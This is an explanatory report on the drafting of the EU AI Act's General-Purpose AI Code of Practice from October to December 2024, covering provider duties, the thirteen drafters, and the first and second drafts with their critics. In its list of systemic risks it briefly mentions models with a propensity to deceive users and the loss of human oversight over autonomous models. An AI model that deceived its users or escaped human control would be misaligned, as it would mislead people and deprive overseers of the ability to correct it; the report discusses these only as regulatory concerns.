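# The EU AI Act, October to December 2024: the first two drafts of the Code of Practice and the new Commission

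## What the Code of Practice was for, and who was chosen to write it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. One short chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

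That chapter took effect on 2 August 2025. It lists duties for the companies concerned but gives very little detail on how to carry them out. The detail was to come from a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies could follow to show that they comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting and in September 2024 appointed thirteen independent experts to write the text. They published a first draft on 14 November and a second on 19 December. A new Commission took office between the two drafts, on 1 December.

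The EU AI Act Newsletter, a fortnightly digest, followed events during these months. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Issues 63 to 67 fall in the last quarter of 2024, and issue 68, of 6 January 2025, covers the second draft. The summaries in MyPodcastData's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* show that the newsletter mostly condenses the work of Brussels reporters, so it is more useful for learning what happened than as evidence for it.

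### The duties

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights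 public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models, or others with an equivalent impact, could cause to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose this risk. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the drafting to outsiders, summarises them: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack. The Act does not define what level of security is adequate.

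Article 51 sorts models into this second group, mainly by a number. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs, the Act presumes systemic risk. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the figure. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six go into computing the model's prediction, and four into working out how to correct it. So:

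training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published both figures, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24 and falls below it. Meta let anyone download the weights of both, but releasing the weights does not exempt a model above the threshold from the documentation duties.

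A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as the number of users, the quality of the training data and the tools the model can access. In its call, the AI Office adds that the threshold should change as the technology does.

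### Why a voluntary code

EU product-safety law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and companies follow. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a law of this type. But in 2024 the relevant standards were not expected before 2026, and a code of practice could fill the gap after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

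The Code also had a political origin. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) describes it as the product of a deadlock. France, Germany and Italy feared that rules on the models themselves would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the European Parliament wanted a full legal framework. The compromise was to put short duties in the law and leave the specifics to codes and standards. By Zenner and Kutterer's account, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, pressed for this, with the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation as the model. This is an insider's account, as Kai Zenner had worked on the negotiations as head of office to the German MEP Axel Voss. He and Kutterer concede that critics expect companies to commit to the minimum under such codes, and that many who reviewed the first disinformation code, from 2018,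 thought companies had done so.

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of the code. The AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, then assess whether the finished text is adequate, and the Commission may approve it and give it "general validity" within the Union. The Act does not define that phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis, points out that it could go as far as binding companies that never signed, and that the Commission had avoided saying which reading it favoured. Article 56(7), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers whose models present no systemic risk sign up to the Article 53 part alone.

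Article 53(4) allows a provider that signs the Code to "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Following a standard gives the provider more, a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies with the law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says signatories get this presumption too, but the Act reserves it for standards. Signing does give a provider an agreed way to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and have the Commission assess them one by one.

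Signing the Code still has practical benefits. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the Commission takes a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting them. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. When the final Code came out in 2025, the Commission also promised that the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That grace period ran until 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the duties with fines.

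Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties applied. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write its own common rules. The drafters missed the May deadline, as the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), recorded.

### Choosing the drafters

The Commission apparently planned at first to begin with model providers alone. In early July 2024, seven MEPs from across the political groups, including Voss, wrote to the AI Office to object that this might let the companies define their own obligations. On 30 July the Office published a call that opened the process much more widely. Providers and other businesses could take part if they had operations in the EU or could prove that they planned them. Civil society and rightsholder groups had to be present in the EU and to represent more than themselves. Academics could join as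 individuals from anywhere. Nearly 1,000 organisations and people applied.

Together they formed the plenary, which could comment on drafts written by the chairs and vice-chairs, whom Zenner and Kutterer called the "de facto pen holders". The AI Office asked for candidates with expertise in the subject, experience of running something similar, and no financial or other interest that could compromise their independence. The work was unpaid, and the AI Office warned that it would be weekly, with intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025.

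On 30 September, the day of the first plenary, the Office named thirteen people in four working groups. The table is based on the Office's list, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted.

| Working group | Name and nationality | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Co-chair, transparency | Director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation; AI researcher with an MIT doctorate; independent board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency |
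| | Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Co-chair, copyright | Law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt; chaired the European Copyright Society in 2023/24 |
| | Rishi Bommasani (US) | Vice-chair, transparency | Stanford researcher on the societal impact of general-purpose models |
| | Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Vice-chair, copyright | Law professor at the University of Ottawa; works on AI, privacy and platform regulation |
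| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Chair | Associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna's Institute of Artificial Intelligence |
| | Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher at Oxford on standards for frontier AI |
| | Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Vice-chair | Independent systems designer; helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical team; formerly at DeepMind |
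| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair | Professor at the Université de Montréal; founder of the Mila institute; Turing Award for work on deep learning |
| | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Vice-chair | Founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin policy non-profit; lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | Vice-chair | Doctoral candidate at Cambridge; co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser |
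| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Chair | Fellow at Stanford; MEP from 2009 to 2019; *Financial Times* columnist |
| | Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Vice-chair | Researcher on AI regulation and the governance of computing power; formerly on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office |
| | Anka Reuel (Germany) | Vice-chair | Doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford; works on technical AI governance |

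Nine of the thirteen sat in groups 2, 3 and 4, which dealt with systemic risk. Most of the drafting effort therefore went into duties that would bind only the few companies above the threshold. The four people in group 1 handled the rules for everyone, including copyright, where far more parties had an interest. The list also leans towards people who study the safety and governance of the most advanced models. Two had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Bengio chaired the international report for which Privitera was lead writer.

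Bengio was the best-known name, and he had made his views on regulation public. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the summer of 2024 he backed SB 1047, a Californian bill covering developers who spend more than $100 million on the computing power to train a model. It would have required them to adopt, follow and disclose a safety and security plan to prevent critical harm, defined as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. According to the newsletter's issue of 2 September 2024, which drew on a Euractiv report, he recommended that the EU take inspiration from the bill in applying its own Act. California's governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, the day before the AI Office announced Bengio's appointment. Its central idea also appears in the Code's drafts, which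 call for providers of the most capable models to have a Safety and Security Framework.

Schaake's book *The Tech Coup*, published that same September, argues that technology companies have taken over functions that belong to states, with little of the accountability that states owe their citizens, and that elected governments should reclaim those functions through binding law. In a 2023 *Financial Times* column, she had warned against letting the chief executives of AI companies shape the rules for AI. These views were somewhat at odds with her new job of helping to write a voluntary code in a process that gave the companies private sessions with the drafters.

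Voss and two other MEPs, the German liberal Svenja Hahn and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, had challenged the appointment process in a written question to the Commission the week before the plenary. According to Kroet, in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, they asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so short a time. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that they doubted the drafters' international expertise. Earlier in the year, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, had urged the Commission to pick an internationally recognised expert to run the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, wrote that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the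 process. Breton had resigned on 16 September.

The Commission had not replied by 30 September, according to Kroet. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* lists the question under 5 December, three weeks after the first draft came out, though that may be when it was registered rather than filed. The list of drafters was a fair answer on international expertise, since three of the thirteen were North Americans and seven held posts at universities in North America or Britain. The MEPs had a stronger case on timing, because two of the nine months between the Act's entry into force and the deadline had passed before the drafters started.

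### How the drafting began

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, all online, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024). The chairs were to write a first draft from the replies to a public consultation, then revise it three times. The working groups would meet after each draft, and participants could comment there or in writing within two weeks. The AI Office expected a final text in April 2025.

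The consultation had drawn almost 430 replies. The AI Office had extended it to 18 September after eleven industry associations, whose members included Google, Meta and Microsoft, complained that six weeks over the summer holidays was too short.

The early results the Commission presented at the plenary showed a split between providers and most other groups. Most of the other groups wanted companies to disclose where their training data came from, including licensed content and material scraped from the web, according to CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*. Providers were less willing, even for the open datasets they had used. The two sides also disagreed about the stricter ways of checking for risk, especially third-party audits. In its reply, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, proposed a compromise on disclosure, with different levels for regulators,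 companies building on a model and end users. That might work for technical documentation, but it is less useful to a rightsholder who wants to know whether a company trained on her books, since as a member of the public she would presumably get the least information.

Unlike other participants, providers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops before each round of drafting, on the ground that the Code was addressed to them. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) set out the agenda for the first, held on 23 October: systemic risk assessment, mitigation and governance, then transparency and copyright. The chairs' questions drew on the companies' consultation replies. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised to send high-level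 minutes to the whole plenary. Zenner and Kutterer had predicted in August that these extra meetings would let the companies "dominate the drafting process". The minutes were a partial check on this, because other participants could learn from them which subjects had come up, but not which company had asked for what. The AI Office planned to circulate the first draft in the week of 4 November, but it came out on 14 November.

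## The first draft, 14 November 2024

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had about six weeks to write the first draft. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, call their 36 pages "light in detail". They wanted agreement on the structure before filling it in, and they planned to settle the details last so that these would reflect the latest developments. They also admit that they ran short of time.

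The draft has four objectives, which follow Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Providers should be able to comply with their obligations, companies that build on a model should be able to understand it, providers should respect copyright, and providers of the most capable models should keep assessing and reducing systemic risks. The 22 measures under these objectives are general commitments, and most divide into more specific sub-measures. For example, Measure 4 commits a signatory to respect opt-outs from text and data mining, and Sub-Measure 4.1 commits it to use only web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure whether a signatory is keeping a commitment, were to form a third level, but the chairs had not written any yet.

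The chairs proposed six principles for the drafting. The Code should fit EU values and fundamental rights, as well as the AI Act and international work, such as the standards of national AI safety institutes. Its demands should be proportionate to the risk and to the size of the provider, with simpler ways for small companies to comply. It should be future-proof, and it should support an "AI safety ecosystem" in which companies, researchers and governments share tools and findings.

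Proportionality and future-proofing are hard to combine. To keep demands proportionate, the chairs wanted rules specific enough for a company to know how to comply. They sketched an "if-then" form, in which certain safeguards must be in place if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. But specific rules go out of date quickly, so the chairs referred companies to outside sources that change over time, such as incident databases and technical standards.

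The draft includes boxes of open questions throughout, many of them about its central terms. The chairs asked which risks deserve priority, how to define levels of severity, what counts as a serious incident, and who outside the provider is qualified to test a model. They also said they were assuming that only a few models, from a few providers, would present systemic risk. If the number grew, they might need to rewrite the measures in tiers and concentrate on the most dangerous models.

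### What every provider would have to do

For the two documentation duties, the chairs went through the Act's annexes item by item, specifying what the authorities could request and what companies building on the model should receive.

| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy, licence, release date and input and output formats | Yes | Yes |
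| Type of model and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Number and types of layers | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and processed its data, and the share from each source | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the datasets, and methods for detecting bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Tests and their results | Yes | No |
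| Hardware and software the model interacts with | No | Yes |

The row on tests is surprising, because test results are an obvious way to show companies building on a model what it can and cannot do. The chairs encouraged providers to consider publishing any of this information but did not commit them to it. They were more specific about the acceptable use policy, which would have to state what users may and may not do, how the provider monitors them, and when it suspends or closes their accounts.

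The documentation measures do not mention the Act's exemption for open-source models. The exemption still applied, as the Commission confirmed in a Q&A reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the exemption and made clear that the copyright rules apply to all providers.

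Under those copyright rules, a signatory would adopt an internal policy covering the whole life of the model and make particular staff responsible for it. Before contracting for someone else's dataset, it would check the dataset's copyright status, and the chairs encouraged it to ask how the supplier had handled opt-outs. It would also try to stop products built on its model from reproducing protected works, for instance by avoiding overfitting, where a model memorises training examples instead of learning general patterns. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from this last commitment.

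The rules on crawling were firmer. Signatories would have to obey robots.txt, and those that also ran a search engine would have to ensure that a website's refusal to be crawled did not make its content harder to find in search results. Otherwise a publisher could protect its articles only by giving up readers from search. Signatories would also take reasonable measures to avoid pirate sites, such as those on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List, and publish the names of their crawlers. They would make only "best efforts" to respect machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt.

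The draft does not cover one of the Act's four basic duties, which is to publish a summary of training content. The AI Office was preparing its own template for the summary, and the European Commission later said to expect a proposal early in 2025.

### The list of systemic risks

The rest of the draft concerned only providers of models with systemic risk. It begins with six risks that a signatory would have to treat as systemic:

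- **Cyber offence:** help with finding or exploiting weaknesses in software.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** help with developing, acquiring or using such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people's inability to control powerful autonomous models.
- **Automated AI research and development:** the use of models to speed up AI development, which could make its results unpredictable.
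- **Persuasion and manipulation:** influence on a large scale, including disinformation and interference in elections.
- **Large-scale discrimination:** illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

A provider could add other risks at its own discretion. The chairs' suggestions included major accidents, mass surveillance and damage to critical infrastructure.

The first draft also sorted the sources of risk into a model's capabilities, propensities and circumstances. Capabilities include writing working attack code, and propensities include a tendency to deceive users. Circumstances include the tools a model can use, how many people use it, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

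### Following one risk through the draft

The provider would set out its policies for assessing and reducing these risks, such as help with cyberattacks, in a Safety and Security Framework. For each model, it would then write up the results in a Safety and Security Report and use the report to decide whether to continue development or release the model.

Suppose a company plans a model that will take 10^26 operations to train, ten times the threshold for systemic risk. It would have to estimate this figure before training began and notify the AI Office. In its framework, it would identify the pathways from the model to serious harm and estimate how likely each one was. In one pathway, criminals with little expertise might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it. The company would choose indicators for this pathway, such as the share of tasks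 the model solves in a hacking test, and estimate when it would build a model that reached them.

Next, the company would sort the capability into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to describe a risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs did not define the tiers, so the company might, for example, put explaining published flaws in a low tier and exploiting new ones unaided in a high tier. For each tier or indicator, the company would list its safeguards. Some would limit what users could do with the model, such as training it to refuse requests for attack code. Others would protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could remove the refusals and run the model unobserved. The theft rules did not apply to weights the provider had published. If no adequate safeguard existed, the company had to say so in the framework.

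Testing would start during training. The chairs gave as an example a check at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency. If efficiency stays constant, a run that grows from 10^24 to 10^26 operations passes three such points:

4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25

Evaluators would have to draw out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it and giving it tools and ample computing power. A hacking test without a real attacker's tools could seriously underestimate the danger.

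Before release, the company would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. It would write up the results with and without safeguards and, before its decision, send the AI Office the same report it used internally. If the model reached the intolerable tier even with safeguards, the company would follow its framework's conditions for stopping development, withholding the model or deleting it.

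These conditions had a large gap, because a company could also set terms for going ahead after all. The chairs gave better safeguards and "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis" as examples. The company would also specify in its framework when a decision needed outside approval, including from the AI Office. The draft gave the AI Office no general power to approve or block a release.

After release, the company would monitor how people used the model and repeat the relevant tests at least every six months, or sooner if circumstances changed. It would also let independent researchers study the model, where appropriate, and promise not to retaliate against legitimate work. If attackers used the model to shut down a hospital's network, the company would have to report the incident and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It would have to report near-misses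 too. But the chairs did not set a deadline in days, and they were still asking when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident. The answer could determine whether the company had to report a cyberattack, because attackers usually combine several tools.

Named executives and the board would be responsible for all this, and the board would receive a yearly assessment of whether the framework was adequate and the company was following it. The company would publish its framework and reports, with redactions for security and commercially sensitive information. It would also set up whistleblowing channels, protect those who used them, and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints once one existed.

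### Two weeks for comments

Discussion began the following Monday. The working groups were to meet from 18 to 21 November and the full plenary on 22 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Each group had one day. According to IEU Monitoring, the chairs reported on their progress and selected participants spoke, while the others could ask questions and respond interactively. At the plenary, the chairs presented the main points from the four days.

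Written comments were due at noon on 28 November. The AI Office's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let participants propose KPIs and rate every measure and sub-measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". Answers could run to 2,000 characters on transparency and copyright but only 500, about 80 words, on systemic risk, although that part had most of the open questions. Participants could also attach longer documents.

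The chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the newsletter summary at My Podcast Data. That is a high number for a fortnight, especially as each organisation could submit only one. The AI Office promised to keep the submissions confidential, so outsiders could read only those comments that participants chose to publish.

### Objections to the risk list

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published its comments in a post on 12 December. In *EU AI Act* (2024), Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee welcomed most of the transparency measures and wanted more of the information made public. Their main complaint was that the six risks favoured remote hazards over likely ones. They called loss of control speculative and help with weapons of mass destruction a remote concern. They thought that persuasion depends too much on context to measure in the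 model alone, and that automated AI research is at most a factor in other risks. They found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, though still hard to tie to measurable features of a model.

Accidental harm from companies using immature AI at enormous scale was missing. Their example was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. Errors in AI-written code could cause something similar. They proposed sorting risks by how the harm comes about: failures in critical settings, security problems that come with scale (such as the mass use of personal data), and abuse that AI makes much cheaper.

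Jernite and Kaffee suspected that the list followed the large developers' own safety frameworks because those companies would accept it more readily. The list does overlap with those frameworks, but at least four of its six risks could have come from the Act itself, which the chairs had to apply. Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, discrimination and disinformation. The criticism is stronger for major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, which the recital also mentions. Under the draft, a signatory had to treat automated AI research as a systemic risk, but treating accidents like the CrowdStrike outage as one was optional.

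The charge that the risks were remote is weaker. It relied on evidence about 2024 models, but the chairs were writing for models that companies would release in 2025 and later. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final Code singled out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The four do not include discrimination, one of the two risks that Jernite and Kaffee thought better grounded.

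They also argued that the list would hurt small developers, who depend on shared research and cannot afford elaborate compliance work on risks that nobody knows how to measure. Few small developers would have faced these rules directly, since training a model above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros by the Commission's estimate. The copyright policy was a more realistic worry, because it applied to every provider. Jernite and Kaffee feared that each company would write its own version, leaving small developers and individual artists to deal with dozens of different policies. The Act requires the policy, so the chairs could not drop it, but they could have offered the common guidance that Hugging Face wanted.

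### Objections to the duties

Lawyers were more concerned with whether the chairs had exceeded their brief. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* pointed to duties that the firm could not find in the Act, including a contact point for copyright complaints and board-level responsibility for systemic risk. Freshfields overstated its case on the contact point, which the chairs only "encouraged" companies to have, but the board's role was a firm commitment. The chairs cited Recital 114, which mentions "accountability and governance processes" as examples of risk management, but recitals help to interpret a law and do not create duties.

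The Commission held that the Code could include additional reporting and outside involvement where providers needed these to comply effectively. A company that disliked the additions could decline to sign. But Freshfields expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets the Act itself, in which case a company might not be able to avoid the additions by refusing to sign.

Rightsholders had reason to find the copyright chapter too weak. Despite calls for disclosure in the consultation, only the AI Office could ask to see a company's record of its data sources and permissions. A novelist could look up the names of a company's crawlers, but not whether they had copied her books. Robots.txt would not help her much either, because only a website's owner can set it and her books may be on someone else's site. The chairs described the chapter as a fair balance between competing interests,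 and its rules on piracy and search results did give rightsholders something. Hugging Face thought some of the requirements would be unworkable for people who build or use open datasets.

Industry worried about cost and confidentiality. Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected providers to call many of the measures unfeasible and to argue that transparency would expose trade secrets. She still thought the draft was balanced, citing its easier terms for small companies and a clause that allowed lighter assessment of a model whose capabilities matched those of models already in safe use. Companies could also redact sensitive commercial information before publishing their reports. Model providers made up only 4% of participants at the September plenary, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. Caroli nevertheless expected the chairs to take the providers'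 views very seriously, because they would have to carry out the rules.

Members of the European Parliament wanted firmer rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, reported to the internal market committee on 12 December. According to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, he called for mandatory sharing of information that would help assess bias in models and compliance with data protection law. His group also wanted a clearer method for deciding what is systemic, and wanted providers to be required to have an independent expert assess the risks and safeguards.

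The chairs had partly met that last request by including a commitment to outside testing before release. But they qualified the broader commitment to independent assessment with "as appropriate", and were still asking when such assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They also had a practical reason for caution. Caroli noted that few qualified evaluators existed and suggested that the national AI safety institutes might eventually fill the gap.

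The MEPs' comments came late. *EU's draft AI-model code of practice to be discussed on Dec. 11* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that their working group was due to discuss the draft on 11 December and to invite the chairs and vice-chairs, who by then would be about to finalise the second draft. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 16 December 2024* (2024) records that Benifei also told the committee that participants needed more time to review the next version. The chairs published the second draft a week later.

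## The second draft, 19 December 2024, and what became of it

The chairs and vice-chairs published their second draft three weeks after comments on the first one closed. During those weeks, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they also presented the first draft to the AI Board's new steering group of national experts on 27 November, reported to the Board itself on 10 December, and met the European Parliament's working group on 11 December.

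The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is about twice as long as the first and far more specific. It also shows signs of haste. One indicator appears twice, under two different measures, and the chairs warn that some passages may be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Six | Five, plus others to consider |
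| Outside testing before release | For all models with systemic risk | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the time of release |
| Reporting near-misses | Required | Encouraged |
| Company's review of its own framework | Yearly | Every six months |
| Going ahead with a model that poses unacceptable risk | Possible after a cost-benefit analysis | Only once safeguards bring the risk down |
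| Contact point for rightsholders | Encouraged | Required |
| Preventing overfitting | Encouraged, small companies exempt | Best efforts from all companies |
| Keeping sites that block AI crawlers visible in search | Required | Encouraged |

### Commitments, measures and indicators

The second draft has 21 commitments. The chairs divided most of them into measures and added sample KPIs, which they called preliminary. Commitment 10, for example, is to collect evidence about a model's risks. Under Measure 10.4, a company would have to draw out the model's full ability when testing it, and the KPI compares the engineering hours it spends on this with the hours it spends on its largest project outside safety. The target is 75% for the highest risks and 33% for lower ones. If engineers put 2,000 hours into getting the best out of a model for the company's main product, the targets would be:

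0.75 × 2,000 = 1,500 hours for the highest risks

0.33 × 2,000 = 660 hours for lower risks

Other indicators would have been less informative. One is the share of identified risks for which a company has defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. It could meet this target by setting the level so high that no model would reach it. Another is whether the company's six-monthly assessments of its framework "yield a positive result", though its own staff could carry out these assessments.

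The chairs also tied the text more closely to the Act. Every commitment but one begins by citing the article it is meant to fulfil. This partly answered lawyers who thought the first draft went beyond the law, but most of the systemic-risk commitments cite Article 55(1), whose duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is broad enough to cover almost anything. Commitment 21, on publishing frameworks and safety reports, cites no article. Providers had objected that publishing the reports went beyond the Act. The chairs kept the commitment but let companies publish a shorter document instead, such as the "system cards" that many already release with their models.

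Smaller providers got easier terms on governance and testing. A large company would need a chief risk officer, a board-level committee and an internal audit function, while a small one could make a single executive responsible and assign oversight to part of its board. Small companies could also rely on existing open-source tests, while large ones had to try to improve on them. On copyright, the chairs mostly kept the duties for small companies but dropped the paperwork. For example, small companies lost their exemption on overfitting and now had to make best efforts to prevent it, but did not have to document those efforts.

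### Five risks and a second list

The chairs cut the compulsory risks from six to five by folding automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They kept cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction but described both more narrowly, limiting the cyber risk, for instance, to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. Persuasion became "large-scale, harmful manipulation", and the chairs dropped loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge as examples. Discrimination stayed on the list but no longer covered intentional misuse, so it would include a bank whose model unintentionally marked down applicants from one ethnic group but not a landlord who used a model to screen them out on purpose.

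The chairs then listed additional risks for consideration, including major accidents, privacy infringements, sexual abuse material and society's reliance on a small number of models. This partly addressed Hugging Face's complaint that accidents were missing. It is unclear how binding the second list would have been, because signatories "commit to considering" these risks in one section and "are invited to draw from" them in another.

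For the first time, the chairs explained how they had chosen the risks. They looked at whether harm would come quickly, spread from one system to another or be irreversible, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. They also asked whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk. Most of these criteria suit sudden catastrophes better than discrimination, which tends to build up through many small decisions. Discrimination therefore fit the criteria less well than the other risks on the list, and it was soon removed.

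The AI Office wrote in a note of its own that the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the Code.

### Outside testing and reporting

Outside testing was one of the most disputed subjects. Providers feared that compulsory testing would become a system of prior approval, while other participants wanted it for the models that worried them most. The chairs settled on requiring outside assessors before release if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself.

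If a company built the first model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, it would need outsiders to assess that risk. A competitor with a similar model six months later could do without them if it had good evidence that its model added nothing new. Each company would decide this itself but would have to explain its decision to the AI Office. If a company searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the assessment internally and give its reasons.

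The chairs were firmer about testing after release. Companies with closed models would have to give outside researchers access and protect them from legal action if the researchers followed agreed rules. A sample KPI set a 30-day limit for granting access after a formal request.

The chairs mostly conceded to the providers on reporting. The AI Office would get the safety report when the model went on sale, and the chairs only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The report also no longer had to be the one the company had used for its own decision. Some respondents had argued that requiring the same report would lead legal departments to vet internal research on risks before staff could begin it. The worry was reasonable, but the change meant that the AI Office would read a justification written for a regulator.

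The chairs adopted the Act's definition of a serious incident. They still set no deadline in days for reporting one, and they stated that reporting was not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies were to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. The chairs left breaches of fundamental-rights law out of this group, although the Act's definition includes them.

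The second draft was much stricter on security. The first had left open which standards should apply, and the second specified SL3, a security level defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At this level, a company should be able to stop well-resourced criminals and its own employees from stealing an unreleased model. The chairs encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for a higher level.

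### Copyright

Rightsholders gained a contact point at every signatory and, except at small companies, a way to lodge complaints. Signatories would also publish a summary of their copyright policy. When they acquired a private dataset, they would have to seek assurances that its supplier had complied with copyright law and check that the assurances were plausible. For public datasets, they might have to examine random samples.

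A complaint had to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which would be difficult for a novelist who cannot see the training data. She would have evidence if a model reproduced a page of her book, but the commitment on overfitting was meant to prevent this. In *Second draft of AI Code of Practice*, the museum network NEMO welcomed the contact point and the overfitting rule as new obligations but noted that they came with caveats.

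The second draft weakened two of the first draft's firmer rules. It no longer required search companies to ensure that a website could block an AI crawler without affecting its search ranking, which had been one of the most useful protections for publishers. The rule against crawling pirate sites now covered only "widely known" ones that operate on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate use.

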